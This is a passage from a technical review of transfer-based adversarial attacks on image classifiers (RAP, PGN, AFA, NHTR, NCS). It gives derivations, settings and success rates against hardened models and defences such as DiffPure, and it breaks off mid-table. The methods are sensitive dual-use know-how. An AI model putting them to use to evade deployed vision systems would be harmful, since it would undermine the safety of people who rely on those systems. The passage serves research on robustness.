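L(w) does not depend on e, so only g · e needs maximising. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · e is at most ‖g‖₂‖e‖₂, and therefore at most ρ‖g‖₂. It reaches that value only if e points in the direction of g and has the full length ρ. The approximate solution is therefore

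ê = ρ g / ‖g‖₂.

For example, if g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.5, then ê is (0.3, 0.4) and the predicted rise in loss is 2.5. If the limit applied to each entry separately, as it does to pixels, the best choice would be the sign step, (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted rise of 3.5.

SAM then computes a second gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original ones:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ê)

where η is the learning rate. This treats ê as a constant, although ê depends on w through g. Accounting for that dependence would require second derivatives. Even so, *K-SAM* (2022) notes that SAM doubles the training time. *Lookbehind-SAM* goes the other way and spends more on the inner problem, since the 2023 method aims to solve it more accurately than one step does.

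The inner search in an attack lowers J, so the same step gives the weak point u = z − ρg/‖g‖₂, or u = z − ξ · sign(g) under a per-pixel limit. Both formulas correspond to the inner loop with K = 1.

### LookSAM

The two gradients in a SAM update have to be computed in sequence, like the inner steps of an attack. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) introduced LookSAM, which computes the second gradient only occasionally. According to *Effective Gradient Sample Size via Variation Estimation for Accelerating Sharpness aware Minimization* (2024), LookSAM does this every five iterations.

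At those iterations, LookSAM splits SAM's gradient gₛ = ∇L(w + ê) into a part parallel to the ordinary gradient g and a perpendicular part, and stores the perpendicular part:

gᵥ = gₛ − (g · gₛ / ‖g‖₂²) g

At the iterations in between, it computes only a fresh g and adds the stored part, rescaled to suit the new gradient:

gₛ ≈ g + κ (‖g‖₂ / ‖gᵥ‖₂) gᵥ

The constant κ sets the weight of the stored part. Suppose g is (2, 0) and gₛ is (1.5, 1). The part of gₛ parallel to g is (1.5, 0), so LookSAM stores the remainder, (0, 1). If the next ordinary gradient is (1.6, 0) and κ is 0.5, LookSAM moves along (1.6, 0.8) without computing a second gradient. Over five iterations it computes 6 gradients, compared with SAM's 10.

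LookSAM resembles variance tuning, which also adds a stored correction to a fresh gradient, but its correction can be four iterations old. Reusing the correction is worthwhile only if the perpendicular part changes slowly. LookSAM also recomputes it on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether a particular iteration needs a new one. *An Adaptive Policy to Employ Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) includes a variant of LookSAM that recomputes the correction only when the squared length of the gradient is unusually large compared with its recent average.

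### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin and colleagues brought the nested problem to transfer attacks with a multi-step inner search. They call the displacement from the adversarial image to the weak point a reverse adversarial perturbation, because it undoes some of the attack. Write n for this displacement. RAP tries to

maximise J(G(z + n), y) over z in B(x, ε), where n minimises J(z + n, y) and no entry of n exceeds ξ.

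G is an optional input transformation, such as random resizing. It appears only in the outer objective, so the inner search for the weak point does not transform the image.

The attack starts from the clean image and takes T outer steps. At each one it

1. sets n to zero,
2. repeats n ← n − γ · sign(∇J(z + n, y)) K times, with γ = ξ/K,
3. updates the image: z ← Π[ z + α · sign(∇J(G(z + n), y)) ].

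K steps of length ξ/K cannot leave the neighbourhood, so the inner loop needs no clipping. The outer update can also use momentum. RAP starts every inner search from zero and carries nothing over from the previous one, so it uses each inner gradient only once.

The late-start version, RAP-LS, skips the inner search for the first S outer steps and runs the underlying attack alone. Qin and colleagues reason that finding the weakest neighbour is wasted effort while the image itself barely fools the surrogate. Their main experiments use T = 400, S = 100 and steps of 2/255 in both loops. The inner radius ξ is 16/255, so K = 8, except in two untargeted attacks, where ξ is 12/255 and K = 6.

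The two-pixel example from the earlier attacks shows what the inner search does. The image is at (1, 1), inside the dip in pixel b, and the inner radius is half a level:

| Inner search | Weak point it finds | Loss there | Next image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic attack) | (1, 1) | 3.4 | (2, 0) |
| 1 step of 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.8 | (2, 2) |
| 2 steps of 0.25 | (0.5, 1) | 2.4 | (2, 0) |
| 4 steps of 0.125 | (0.5, 1.25) | 2.3 | (2, 2) |
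| Exact solution | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | (2, 2) |

More inner steps find a lower loss, but a lower loss does not always give a better outer step. The two-step search crosses the dip in b and then steps back into it, so the attack again follows the misleading gradient. The one-step search solves the inner problem less well but still moves the image in the right direction, because the outer step uses only the signs of the gradient at the weak point.

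### How far to search, how finely and when

Qin and colleagues tested the settings of the inner optimisation on targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate. They plot the results as curves without giving the numbers, so only the direction of each effect is clear.

At a fixed radius, more inner steps gave a higher success rate. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a more accurate inner search improves transfer, but it does not isolate the effect of accuracy. A single step of length ξ moves almost every pixel to the edge of the neighbourhood, while several shorter steps can change direction and end closer to the image. More steps may therefore help by finding a lower loss or by keeping the weak point nearer the image.

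They also tried radii of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 levels. Larger radii generally gave better transfer, but the gains became small at the largest radii when the target was Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The inner step stayed at 2 levels, so a radius of 2 meant one inner step and a radius of 20 meant ten. The results therefore combine the effect of searching further with the effect of computing more gradients.

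The preferred radius of 16/255 also conflicts with the stated objective of finding an image whose loss is high throughout its neighbourhood. The radius equals the perturbation budget, so the neighbourhood of every permitted adversarial image contains the clean photograph. An exact inner search would therefore return a loss no higher than the clean photograph's, which is close to zero if the surrogate classifies it confidently. RAP's success at this radius probably comes from gradients at points where the attack is moderately weakened, which an incomplete search can find.

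Qin and colleagues do show that RAP finds regions that are flatter on average. They moved finished images in 20 random directions and averaged the change in the surrogate's loss, which was smaller with RAP than without it for all four attacks they plotted. But this average indicates little about the worst direction, and they measured it on the surrogate rather than on a target model.

In tests with S, the starting step of the inner search, set from 0 to 200, a later start improved transfer in most cases, with little further gain beyond 100. An early start hurts because RAP makes slower progress than the basic attack at first, as the untargeted results show. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the basic attack succeeded 67.4% of the time after 10 steps and RAP only 26.7%. After 100 steps the rates were 79.9% for the basic attack and 84.8% for RAP, and after 400 they were 79.2% and 91.5%. With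 momentum, RAP needed about 100 steps to catch up. The usual test of ten outer steps would therefore greatly understate how well RAP does in a long run.

### Results on untargeted and targeted attacks

Qin and colleagues used the standard images and perturbation budget and averaged over three random seeds. They added RAP to the basic attack, to MI-FGSM and to attacks with input transformations. DI randomly resizes and pads the image, TI shifts it, SI rescales its pixel values, and Admix mixes in small amounts of other images. For targeted attacks they replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which raises the network's raw score for the desired label. The table gives success rates in percent from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, a difficult pairing that leaves room for improvement:

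| Underlying attack | Untargeted: alone | With RAP | With RAP-LS | Targeted: alone | With RAP | With RAP-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 34.6 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 50.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| DI | 57.7 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| Admix | 77.7 | 87.4 | 92.6 | 5.8 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| MI-TI-DI | 85.7 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 10.9 | 28.3 | 33.2 |
| MI-TI-DI-Admix | 98.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 64.1 |

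RAP raised the success rate of untargeted attacks in 71 of 72 cases, covering six underlying attacks and twelve pairings of surrogate and target. The exception was the basic attack from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, where the success rate fell from 53.7% to 53.0%. The average gain ranged from 6.3 percentage points with Admix to 16.3 with MI-FGSM. Gains were smaller with strong combinations of transformations, partly because these already succeeded on nearly every image. RAP-LS added an average of 6.9 points to MI-TI-DI but only 1.7 to MI-TI-DI-Admix.

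Differences between the methods are clearer in targeted attacks, because few methods come close to 100% success. RAP-LS raised the targeted success rate of MI-TI-DI by an average of 14.2 points and that of MI-TI-DI-Admix by 9.3. The late start also mattered more than in untargeted attacks. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, plain RAP lowered the success rate of MI-TI-DI-Admix from 91.4% to 89.4%, while RAP with the late start raised it to 93.6%. RAP did little for attacks that hardly transferred to begin with. Targeted success rates for the basic attack from Inception-v3 stayed below 1% with or without it.

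RAP's benefit partly overlaps with that of a better loss function. For MI-TI-DI attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, RAP-LS raised targeted success from 45.5% to 85.9% under cross-entropy, but only from 74.9% to 88.5% under the logit loss. Adding the inner search therefore narrowed the gap between the two loss functions from 29.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

On the same pairing, attacks that sample neighbours without searching for the weakest one succeeded less often than RAP-LS, which reached 88.5%. Enhanced momentum reached 79.1% and variance tuning 82.5% when added to the logit-loss attack. Averaging over ten random resizings per step reached 76.9%. Adding that averaging to plain RAP raised its success from 78.2% to 86.1%, so the two techniques don't simply duplicate each other.

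RAP's results against hardened models were uneven. Qin and colleagues made images using four surrogates together and tested them on several defences. Averaged over three combinations of transformations, RAP-LS raised the success rate by 9.8 and 14.1 points against two networks hardened with single-step adversarial images. Against a ResNet-50 that had gone through multi-step adversarial training with a per-pixel budget of 4/255, it raised the success rate of MI-TI-DI only from 32.4% to 34.4%. Against feature denoising, which combines adversarial training with layers that filter the network's internal signals, the rate rose from 44.1% to 44.4%. The gain was larger against another ResNet-50 with multi-step training, this one hardened against perturbations of limited overall length, where the rate rose from 42.5% to 59.5%.

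For feature denoising, Qin and colleagues suggest that smoother decision boundaries make it harder for the attack to leave a poor region, and that a budget of 16/255 is too small against a network trained with the same budget. Raising the attack's budget to 20/255 increased the gain from 0.3 to 2.4 points. This result fits their second suggestion, but it comes from only one attack and one defence.

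### The price of the nested loop

RAP-LS needs one backpropagation for each outer step, plus K more for each outer step after the late start:

T + (T − S) × K

With T = 400, S = 100 and K = 8, the method takes 2,800 backpropagations per image, seven times as many as the underlying attack. Without the late start it would take 3,600. Giving the basic attack more steps would not have produced the same gains, since its success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was slightly lower after 400 steps than after 100.

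Qin and colleagues regard the amount of computation as secondary because the attacker does it offline, before testing any target. It still limits how many models a defender can test. Using a single inner step would reduce the number of gradient computations to 700 per image, although the curves for targeted attacks suggest that the attacks would transfer less well.

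## Penalising the gradient and avoiding second derivatives, 2023 to 2025

If displacements are limited to length ρ, as in SAM, the lowest loss near an image is roughly the loss at the image minus ρ‖g‖₂. An attack can therefore drop the inner search and maximise this penalised loss directly. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) had used the equivalent penalty to train a network's weights, and Ge and colleagues adapted the idea to transfer attacks in 2023, calling their attack PGN ("penalizing gradient norm"). *GNP Attack* (Wu, Luo and Wunsch, 2023) uses the same kind of penalty.

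PGN's full objective is to

maximise over z in B(x, ε) the value of [ J(z, y) − λ · the maximum over u in B(z, ξ) of ‖∇J(u, y)‖₂ ],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty has to look at neighbours because the gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat. The two differ only in how fast the gradient grows as one moves away.

Finding the steepest neighbour would take another inner search, so Ge and colleagues use a random one. They also assume that raising the loss at this neighbour has the same effect as raising it at z, which leaves a simpler problem:

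maximise J(u, y) − λ‖∇J(u, y)‖₂, with u drawn at random from B(z, ξ).

### From second derivatives to two gradients

To climb this objective, the attack needs its gradient. Write g for ∇J(u, y) and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which gradient entry i changes when pixel j changes. By the chain rule, the derivative of ‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + … + gₙ²) with respect to pixel j is

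(g₁H₁ⱼ + … + gₙHₙⱼ) / ‖g‖₂,

which is entry j of Hg/‖g‖₂. The gradient of the penalised loss is therefore

g − λHg/‖g‖₂ = g + λHv, where v = −g/‖g‖₂.

The vector v has length 1 and points down the loss. For an image of 299 × 299 pixels, H has about 72 billion entries, but the attack needs only the product Hv, which is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. It can estimate that rate by taking a short step of length h and computing the gradient again:

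Hv ≈ ( ∇J(u + hv, y) − g ) / h

Substituting this into the previous formula gives

g + λHv ≈ (1 − δ)g + δ∇J(u + hv, y), where δ = λ/h.

The attack no longer needs second derivatives, only a weighted mix of two ordinary gradients. The second gradient is taken a distance h down the loss, where SAM's one-step inner search would land. With δ = 1, the attack uses only that gradient and becomes a one-step inner search from a random starting point. With δ = 0, it only samples neighbours. PGN uses δ = 0.5, so its penalty amounts to giving the inner-search gradient half the weight.

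### Checking the approximation

If the loss for two pixels a and b is J = 0.6a + 0.8b + a² + ab and λ is 0.5, the gradient at (0, 0) is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, so v is (−0.6, −0.8). The Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), which gives Hv = (−2, −0.6) and an exact penalised gradient of (−0.4, 0.5). The attack would raise both pixels without the penalty, but the penalty makes it lower a because the loss gets steeper quickly as a rises.

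For the finite difference with h = 1, the second point is (−0.6, −0.8) and the gradient there is (−1.4, 0.2). Averaging this with (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.4, 0.5), the exact answer. The gradient of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so any h would work equally well.

Adding a³ to the loss leaves the exact answer at (0, 0) unchanged, but it adds 3a² to the first gradient entry everywhere else. The estimate now depends on h:

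| Step h | δ = λ/h | Gradient at the second point | Estimated penalised gradient | Direction for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (−0.32, 0.20) | (0.14, 0.50) | Up (wrong) |
| 0.5 | 1 | (−0.13, 0.50) | (−0.13, 0.50) | Down |
| 0.1 | 5 | (0.41, 0.74) | (−0.35, 0.50) | Down |
| Exact | – | – | (−0.40, 0.50) | Down |

The error in the first entry is 0.54h, which at h = 1 is large enough to reverse the step for a. A central difference removes this error completely by computing gradients at u + hv and u − hv and dividing their difference by 2h, but it needs a third gradient.

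### How close the approximation comes in practice

Ge and colleagues compared the finite difference with an exact calculation, using the basic attack and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent, with the time for 1,000 images:

| Version | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.8 | 19.1 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 52 s | 1,631 MiB |
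| Exact second derivatives | 39.2 | 30.2 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 470 s | 7,887 MiB |
| Finite difference | 37.9 | 28.6 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 96 s | 1,631 MiB |

The exact version outperformed the finite difference on all four targets, but only by 0.9 to 1.6 points, so the finite difference kept nearly 90% of the average gain. The perturbations from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90. If every pixel value had moved to the edge of the budget, about 95% of the values would have moved in the same direction in both versions.

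Ge and colleagues say that, in theory, the exact version needs resources proportional to the square of the image size, and they attribute its much smaller measured requirements to fast graphics processors and the modest image size. A simpler explanation is that their software never built the Hessian, which would fill almost 290 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, while the exact version used about eight. The product Hv is the gradient of the number g · v with v held fixed, so a program can compute it exactly by backpropagating through its own gradient calculation. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses such a method, which Pearlmutter published in 1994, and notes that its running time grows only linearly. The finite difference therefore reduces time and memory by a factor of about five, which is useful but far less than the theoretical comparison suggests.

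A similar trade-off appears in network training. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) computed a gradient penalty with finite differences and got a validation accuracy of 94.20%, compared with 94.34% using the exact product. In its timing comparison, training took 3 hours 14 minutes with the finite difference, 8 hours 40 minutes with the exact product, and 4 hours 27 minutes with central differences, which did not clearly improve accuracy.

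### What the penalty adds to random sampling

The complete PGN attack takes ten steps with momentum. At each one it draws 20 random neighbours, mixes two gradients for each and averages the results. Ge and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks from an Inception-v3 surrogate. Success rates are in percent, and the last column averages four vision transformers and related networks:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Hardened Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | Transformer average |
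|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.0 | 22.6 | 10.9 | 20.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 74.8 | 41.6 | 25.0 | 36.1 |
| EMI-FGSM | 80.7 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 31.7 |
| RAP | 84.5 | 56.9 | 31.9 | 44.5 |
| PGN | 90.6 | 64.6 | 45.3 | 57.0 |

PGN beat RAP on every target and took 29.85 seconds for a batch of ten images, compared with 207.19 for RAP. But most of PGN's advantage over MI-FGSM comes from averaging over neighbours, and several of Ge and colleagues' tests indicate that the penalty adds little.

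In one experiment, Ge and colleagues shortened the finite-difference step. They apparently kept δ at 0.5, and since λ = δh, a shorter step also weakens the penalty, so the experiment does not test accuracy alone. With a step of 0.00001 instead of 1.6/255, the penalty practically disappears. Success on Inception-v4 fell from 91.6% to 85.3%, and on two other targets by 5.6 and 6.7 points. When the step is very small, the attack degrades to MI-FGSM averaged over 20 neighbours, not to MI-FGSM alone as Ge and colleagues say. The averaged version still does over 30 points better than MI-FGSM alone.

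They also tried the reverse, adding the two-gradient mix without random sampling to six existing attacks. Average success over seven models, including the surrogate, rose by 2.2 to 5.1 points. For MI-FGSM it rose from 43.3% to 46.5%, while the full PGN attack averages 76.7% on the same models.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, a later paper from another group, gives a similar figure. It reports separate results for PGN and for momentum with 20 random neighbours and no penalty. PGN did better by 2.3 to 6.9 points on the six targets that appear in both sets of results. The second gradient doubles the computation for a gain of about five points.

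PGN's printed algorithm has the same scaling problem as NI-FGSM's. The step-size test confirms that the experiments must have used a larger scale, because under the printed formula the two gradients would be practically identical at the default step, and shortening the step would have changed nothing.

PGN draws its neighbours from within 3ε, or 48 levels per pixel. The derivation assumes a small neighbourhood, but this one, like RAP's, is large enough to always contain the clean photograph. Transfer to normally trained models peaked at that radius, while transfer to hardened models kept rising until about 4.5ε. A random neighbour at this distance is a very noisy version of the image, so the attack has to work despite that noise. This may explain PGN's success better than the penalised objective does.

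### Does the penalty work by making the maximum flatter?

To validate their assumption that flat maxima transfer better, Ge and colleagues added the penalty, measured at a single random neighbour, to the basic attack and to MI-FGSM. Average success on target models rose by 5.3 and 7.2 points, respectively. This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but the experiment did not measure how flat the loss was around the finished images. Their evidence on flatness consists of plots of the surrogate's loss around a few images.

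*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) measured the link between flatness and transferability. It ranked attacks including MI-FGSM, RAP and PGN by transferability and by the standard deviation of the loss, a measure of how uneven the surrounding surface is. The rank correlation was −0.92 with a ResNet-50 surrogate and −1 with Inception-v3, so attacks that reached flatter regions almost always transferred better. But the comparison covers only a handful of attacks, and the stronger ones tend to sample more neighbours, which could improve flatness and transfer separately.

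### Deceptive flatness

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* argues that a small gradient can itself mislead an attack. It distinguishes two measures over a neighbourhood of radius ξ:

- Zeroth-order flatness, Ψ₀, is the largest drop in loss from the adversarial image to any neighbour. RAP tries to keep it small.
- First-order flatness, Ψ₁, is ξ times the largest gradient length in the neighbourhood. PGN tries to keep it small.

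The "deceptive" case is a small flat area close to sharp changes in the loss, where the paper predicts PGN will get stuck. The paper illustrates this with a drawing but does not count how often it happens. Its own proof also shows that Ψ₀ can never exceed Ψ₁ for displacements of length at most ξ, because the loss cannot drop by more than the steepest gradient times the distance travelled. A region with a truly small Ψ₁ therefore cannot contain a large drop. PGN can still get stuck near sharp changes, because it checks random neighbours instead of the steepest one and because the changes may lie outside the neighbourhood.

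The proposed remedy, the Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA), penalises both measures:

maximise J(z, y) − λ [ βΨ₀ + (1 − β)Ψ₁ ]

The paper also derives a guarantee that the target's loss, averaged over the neighbourhood, is at least the surrogate's loss at z, minus the bracketed term, minus the largest discrepancy between the two models' losses. The attack can reduce the bracketed term but not the discrepancy, so if the two models differ a lot, the guarantee is too weak to be useful, however flat the surrogate's loss. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound with the same two components. Its attack therefore runs a RAP-style search on each of several deliberately different surrogates.

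### The sign problem in AFA

AFA approximates both penalties with finite differences, using four gradients per random neighbour:

1. g₀ at the neighbour u₀,
2. g₁ a step from u₀ against g₀,
3. g₂ at u₂, a step from u₀ against the difference g₁ − g₀,
4. g₃ a step from u₂ against g₂.

It then combines them as

g₀ + λ [ β(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β)(g₃ − g₂) ].

The first difference represents the drop in loss and the second represents the gradient length. Both are computed as PGN's finite difference, one at u₀ and the other at u₂.

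When the paper plots the average of this combined gradient over the iterations, it turns negative after about the seventh step. The designers read this as the attack starting to move the wrong way. They repair it by adding the neighbouring gradients directly:

g₀ + λ [ β(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β)(g₃ − g₂) ] + g₁ + g₂ + g₃

The repair clearly raised success on six target models, but its explanation is doubtful. A gradient has one sign per pixel value, and a negative average means only that the decreases outweigh the increases. Whether a small step raises the loss depends on how well the step agrees with the gradient pixel by pixel. A penalty is also supposed to reverse the sign at individual pixels, as it did for a in the quadratic example.

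The default settings make the explanation even harder to accept. With λ = 0.0032 and β = 0.5, each difference has a weight of 0.0016, so an entry of the difference would have to be about 600 times as large as the matching entry of g₀ to reverse its sign. After the repair, the four gradients have weights of 0.9984, 1.0016, 0.9984 and 1.0016. AFA is therefore almost exactly a plain sum of gradients at four nearby points, and the flatness penalty it was derived from has hardly any influence on the step.

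Adversarial examples made with that sum transfer well. With Inception-v3 as the source model, AFA reached success rates of 95.2% on Inception-v4 and 73.0% on a hardened Inception-v3, compared with 90.5% and 64.4% for PGN. Part of the gain comes from placing the neighbours differently. AFA shifts each one by 2.4 levels according to the gradients of the neighbours already sampled at that step, which added between 0.3 and 2.9 points. As printed, the shift is in the direction that increases the loss. Because each shift depends on earlier neighbours, the attack can no longer process all 20 at once.

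The paper's comparison of finite-difference schemes is informative for the same reason. Central differences approximate the derivative more accurately, but the one-sided version that steps down the loss did better:

| Scheme, from Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward (down the loss) | 95.2 | 50.9 |
| Central | 94.2 | 46.5 |
| Backward | 91.0 | 43.1 |

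This suggests that gradients from further down the loss transfer better, especially to hardened models. It is probably little evidence about the accuracy of second derivatives, since AFA essentially sums gradients.

### Penalising curvature directly

A gradient penalty measures slope. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, Long, Tian and colleagues (2025) penalise curvature instead. Their attack, negative Hessian trace regularisation (NHTR), adds λ times the trace of the Hessian to the loss. The trace, H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ, is the sum of the curvatures along every pixel axis. At a smooth maximum the loss curves downwards, so the trace is negative, and the sharper the peak, the more negative it gets. Adding the trace therefore penalises sharp peaks, whereas subtracting it, as one would to minimise it, would reward them.

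They start from Hutchinson's estimator. Draw a random vector r whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the sum of all the terms Hᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ, the terms with i ≠ j average to zero and those with i = j average to Hᵢᵢ, so the average of the whole sum is the trace. For any one r, this sum is the curvature along r, which a second difference approximates:

[ J(u + hr) + J(u − hr) − 2J(u) ] / h²

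Averaging over many random vectors would take a lot of computation, so NHTR uses only the gradient direction, on the grounds that curvature tends to be high there. The result is no longer an estimate of the trace. For example, if the loss has curvature −4 along one pixel and −1 along another, the trace is −5, but NHTR's estimate is −1 when the gradient points along the second pixel. Long and colleagues claim that NHTR penalises curvature in all directions, which is true of the original objective but not of the attack they ran.

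With h² absorbed into λ, the objective becomes

J(u) + λ [ J(u + hr) + J(u − hr) − 2J(u) ] = δJ(u) + ((1 − δ)/2) [ J(u + hr) + J(u − hr) ], where δ = 1 − 2λ.

If r is treated as fixed, the gradient of the objective is a weighted average of three gradients, one at the neighbour and one on each side of it. EMI-FGSM similarly averages gradients at points along the direction of the previous step's gradient.

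The sign argument does not cover the start of the attack, because the clean image is close to a minimum of J, where the added term rewards more curvature. For Inception and ResNet surrogates, the exact trace is not negative even near a maximum. These networks use units that output either zero or their input, so their raw scores are linear in the pixels until a unit switches on or off. Cross-entropy applied to linear scores never curves downwards. Peaks can still form where units switch, like the ridge of a tent, which has straight sides and no second derivative at the top. A second difference across the ridge is negative, so for these surrogates the approximation can measure sharpness that the exact Hessian misses.

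Long and colleagues report a negative trace of 5.2 for NHTR's images, compared with 9.3 for PGN's and 12.5 for RAP's. In transfer, average success over five normally trained targets rose as follows:

| Surrogate | RAP | PGN | NHTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 53.8 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9 | 69.3 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B | 58.3 | 62.9 | 67.8 |

On a hardened Inception-v3, NHTR succeeded 70.8% of the time and PGN 65.4%. Both did poorly against DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. NHTR succeeded against DiffPure 11.3% of the time and PGN 7.1%, with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255.

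For 100 batches of ten images, PGN took 689 seconds, NHTR 813 and RAP 4,072. NHTR computes 1.5 times as many gradients as PGN but took only 1.18 times as long in that run. For a single batch, it took 1.58 times as long (33.3 seconds against 21.1).

The best settings of all three attacks give their gradients nearly equal weight:

| Attack | Gradients for each random neighbour | Share of each gradient | Gradients per image |
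|---|---|---|---|
| PGN | At the neighbour and down the loss | 0.50, 0.50 | 400 |
| NHTR | At the neighbour, down and up the loss | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 600 |
| AFA | At the neighbour and three further points | About 0.25 each | 800 |

NHTR and AFA are derived very differently, but they beat PGN by similar margins. From Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121, NHTR gained 5.7 points and AFA 4.6. To Inception-ResNet-v2, NHTR gained 4.6 and AFA 5.8. Neither paper tests PGN with extra neighbours to match the number of gradients. Extra neighbours would probably not have made up the difference, because PGN's success on normally trained models levels off after about 12. The improvement therefore seems to depend on where the extra gradients come from as well as how many there are.

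## Solving the inner problem with gradients already computed, 2024 to 2025

PGN, AFA and NHTR all compute extra gradients around each random neighbour. In May 2024 Qiu and colleagues proposed neighborhood conditional sampling (NCS), which avoids these extra gradients. NCS replaces the inner search with a slight shift of each random neighbour before computing its gradient, and it chooses the direction of the shift from gradients it computed one and two steps earlier. Qiu and colleagues call this shortcut previous gradient inversion approximation (PGIA). NCS computes one gradient per neighbour, or 200 per image, compared with 400 for PGN.

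### High average loss and low spread

Let J₁, …, J_N be the losses at N neighbours of the adversarial image z. NCS scores the image by

L = E − λσ,

where E is the average of these losses and σ is their standard deviation. The score is high when the losses are both high and similar, as they are around a flat maximum. The full problem is to

maximise over z in B(x, ε) the value of [ the minimum of L over points u′ᵢ in B(uᵢ, γ) ], where each uᵢ is a random point in B(z, ξ).

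RAP searches for a single worst point near the image, whereas NCS searches for a slightly worse point near each of 20 random ones and then raises their losses together. By default, the sampling radius ξ is 2ε (32 levels) and the search radius γ is 0.15ε (2.4 levels).

The constant λ is α/T, which is about 0.0006 at the usual settings. To see how much influence this leaves for the standard deviation, differentiate the score with respect to the loss at one neighbour:

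∂L/∂Jᵢ = (1/N) [ 1 − λ(Jᵢ − E)/σ ]

The gradient of L is therefore a weighted average of the neighbours' gradients, with slightly more weight on neighbours whose loss is below average. The weight of a neighbour whose loss is one standard deviation from the average differs from an equal share by 0.06%. None of 20 values can lie more than √19 (about 4.4) standard deviations from their average, so no weight can differ from an equal share by more than 0.3%. If three neighbours had losses of 4, 6 and 8, the average would be 6 and the score 5.999.

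At these settings NCS simply averages the gradients at its shifted neighbours. Any advantage over random sampling has to come from the shift.

### Why random neighbours find so little

Qiu and colleagues say that with plain random sampling, most sampled points come to have similar losses as the attack progresses. This makes the standard deviation term ineffective and leaves the attack stuck in a poor local maximum. They plot and describe this trend but don't report its size in numbers.

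The observation may be right, but the explanation is doubtful. The weights above depend on how many standard deviations a loss is from the average, so they do not shrink when all the losses move closer together. The term also had almost no effect to begin with, because λ was 0.0006.

The number of pixels gives a better argument for shifting the neighbours. A random neighbour of z is z + r, where the entries of r are independent and uniform between −ξ and +ξ. In the straight-line approximation, the loss changes by g₁r₁ + … + gₙrₙ. Each rᵢ has mean 0 and variance ξ²/3, so the variance of the sum is ‖g‖₂²ξ²/3 and a typical change is ξ‖g‖₂/√3. The worst neighbour at the same radius lowers the loss by ξ‖g‖₁. If all 268,203 entries of the gradient had the same size, ‖g‖₁ would be 518 times ‖g‖₂, and the worst drop would be about 900 times the typical random change. Real gradients are less even,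 which makes the ratio smaller, but 20 random points still have practically no chance of including one where the attack is much weaker.

By the same calculation, if all gradient entries have equal magnitude, moving every pixel by 2.4 levels against the exact sign of the gradient lowers the loss by 67 times the typical change from random displacements of up to 32 levels. With only 51% of the signs right, the shift would still lower the loss by more than that typical change. These figures are rough because the straight-line approximation is unreliable over such distances, but they suggest that a stale gradient can be useful even if it predicts the current signs only slightly better than chance.

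### The attack line by line

NCS starts from the clean image, with the momentum and all stored gradients set to zero. At each of ten steps, numbered from t = 0, it does the following:

1. Draw a random neighbour uᵢ within ξ of the current image.
2. Shift it: u′ᵢ = uᵢ − γ · sign(gₜ₋₂,ᵢ − gₜ₋₁,ᵢ), using the gradients it stored under the same index i at the two previous steps.
3. Compute the gradient gₜ,ᵢ at u′ᵢ and store it.
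4. Repeat lines 1 to 3 for all 20 neighbours and average their gradients.
5. Update the momentum and the image as MI-FGSM does, with this average as the new gradient.

The printed algorithm also clips each shifted neighbour to within γ of its random starting point, which has no effect because the shift is never longer than γ. The paper's formula for the momentum divides each gradient by its own size before averaging. The algorithm omits this step, so neighbours with large gradients contribute more to the average.

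### Two rules for the shift

Qiu and colleagues give two rules for line 2. With the index i left out, they are:

original: u′ = u − γ · sign(gₜ₋₁)

refined: u′ = u − γ · sign(gₜ₋₂ − gₜ₋₁)

The original rule is the one-step inner search, using the previous gradient instead of the current one. The refined rule is the default because it gave better transfer in the paper's tests.

PGIA's reuse of gradients depends on their agreeing across the whole sampling region. The stated justification is that the gradient from one step is a good approximation for the next. Consecutive images are close, at most 1.6 levels apart in any pixel, but NCS draws new random neighbours at every step, so neighbour 7 at one step and neighbour 7 at the next differ by about 21 levels on average in a given pixel. A stored gradient is therefore no better a guide to the new neighbour 7 than to any other neighbour.

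A three-pixel example, with γ at 2.4 levels, shows how far apart the rules can be:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gₜ₋₂ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| gₜ₋₁ | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
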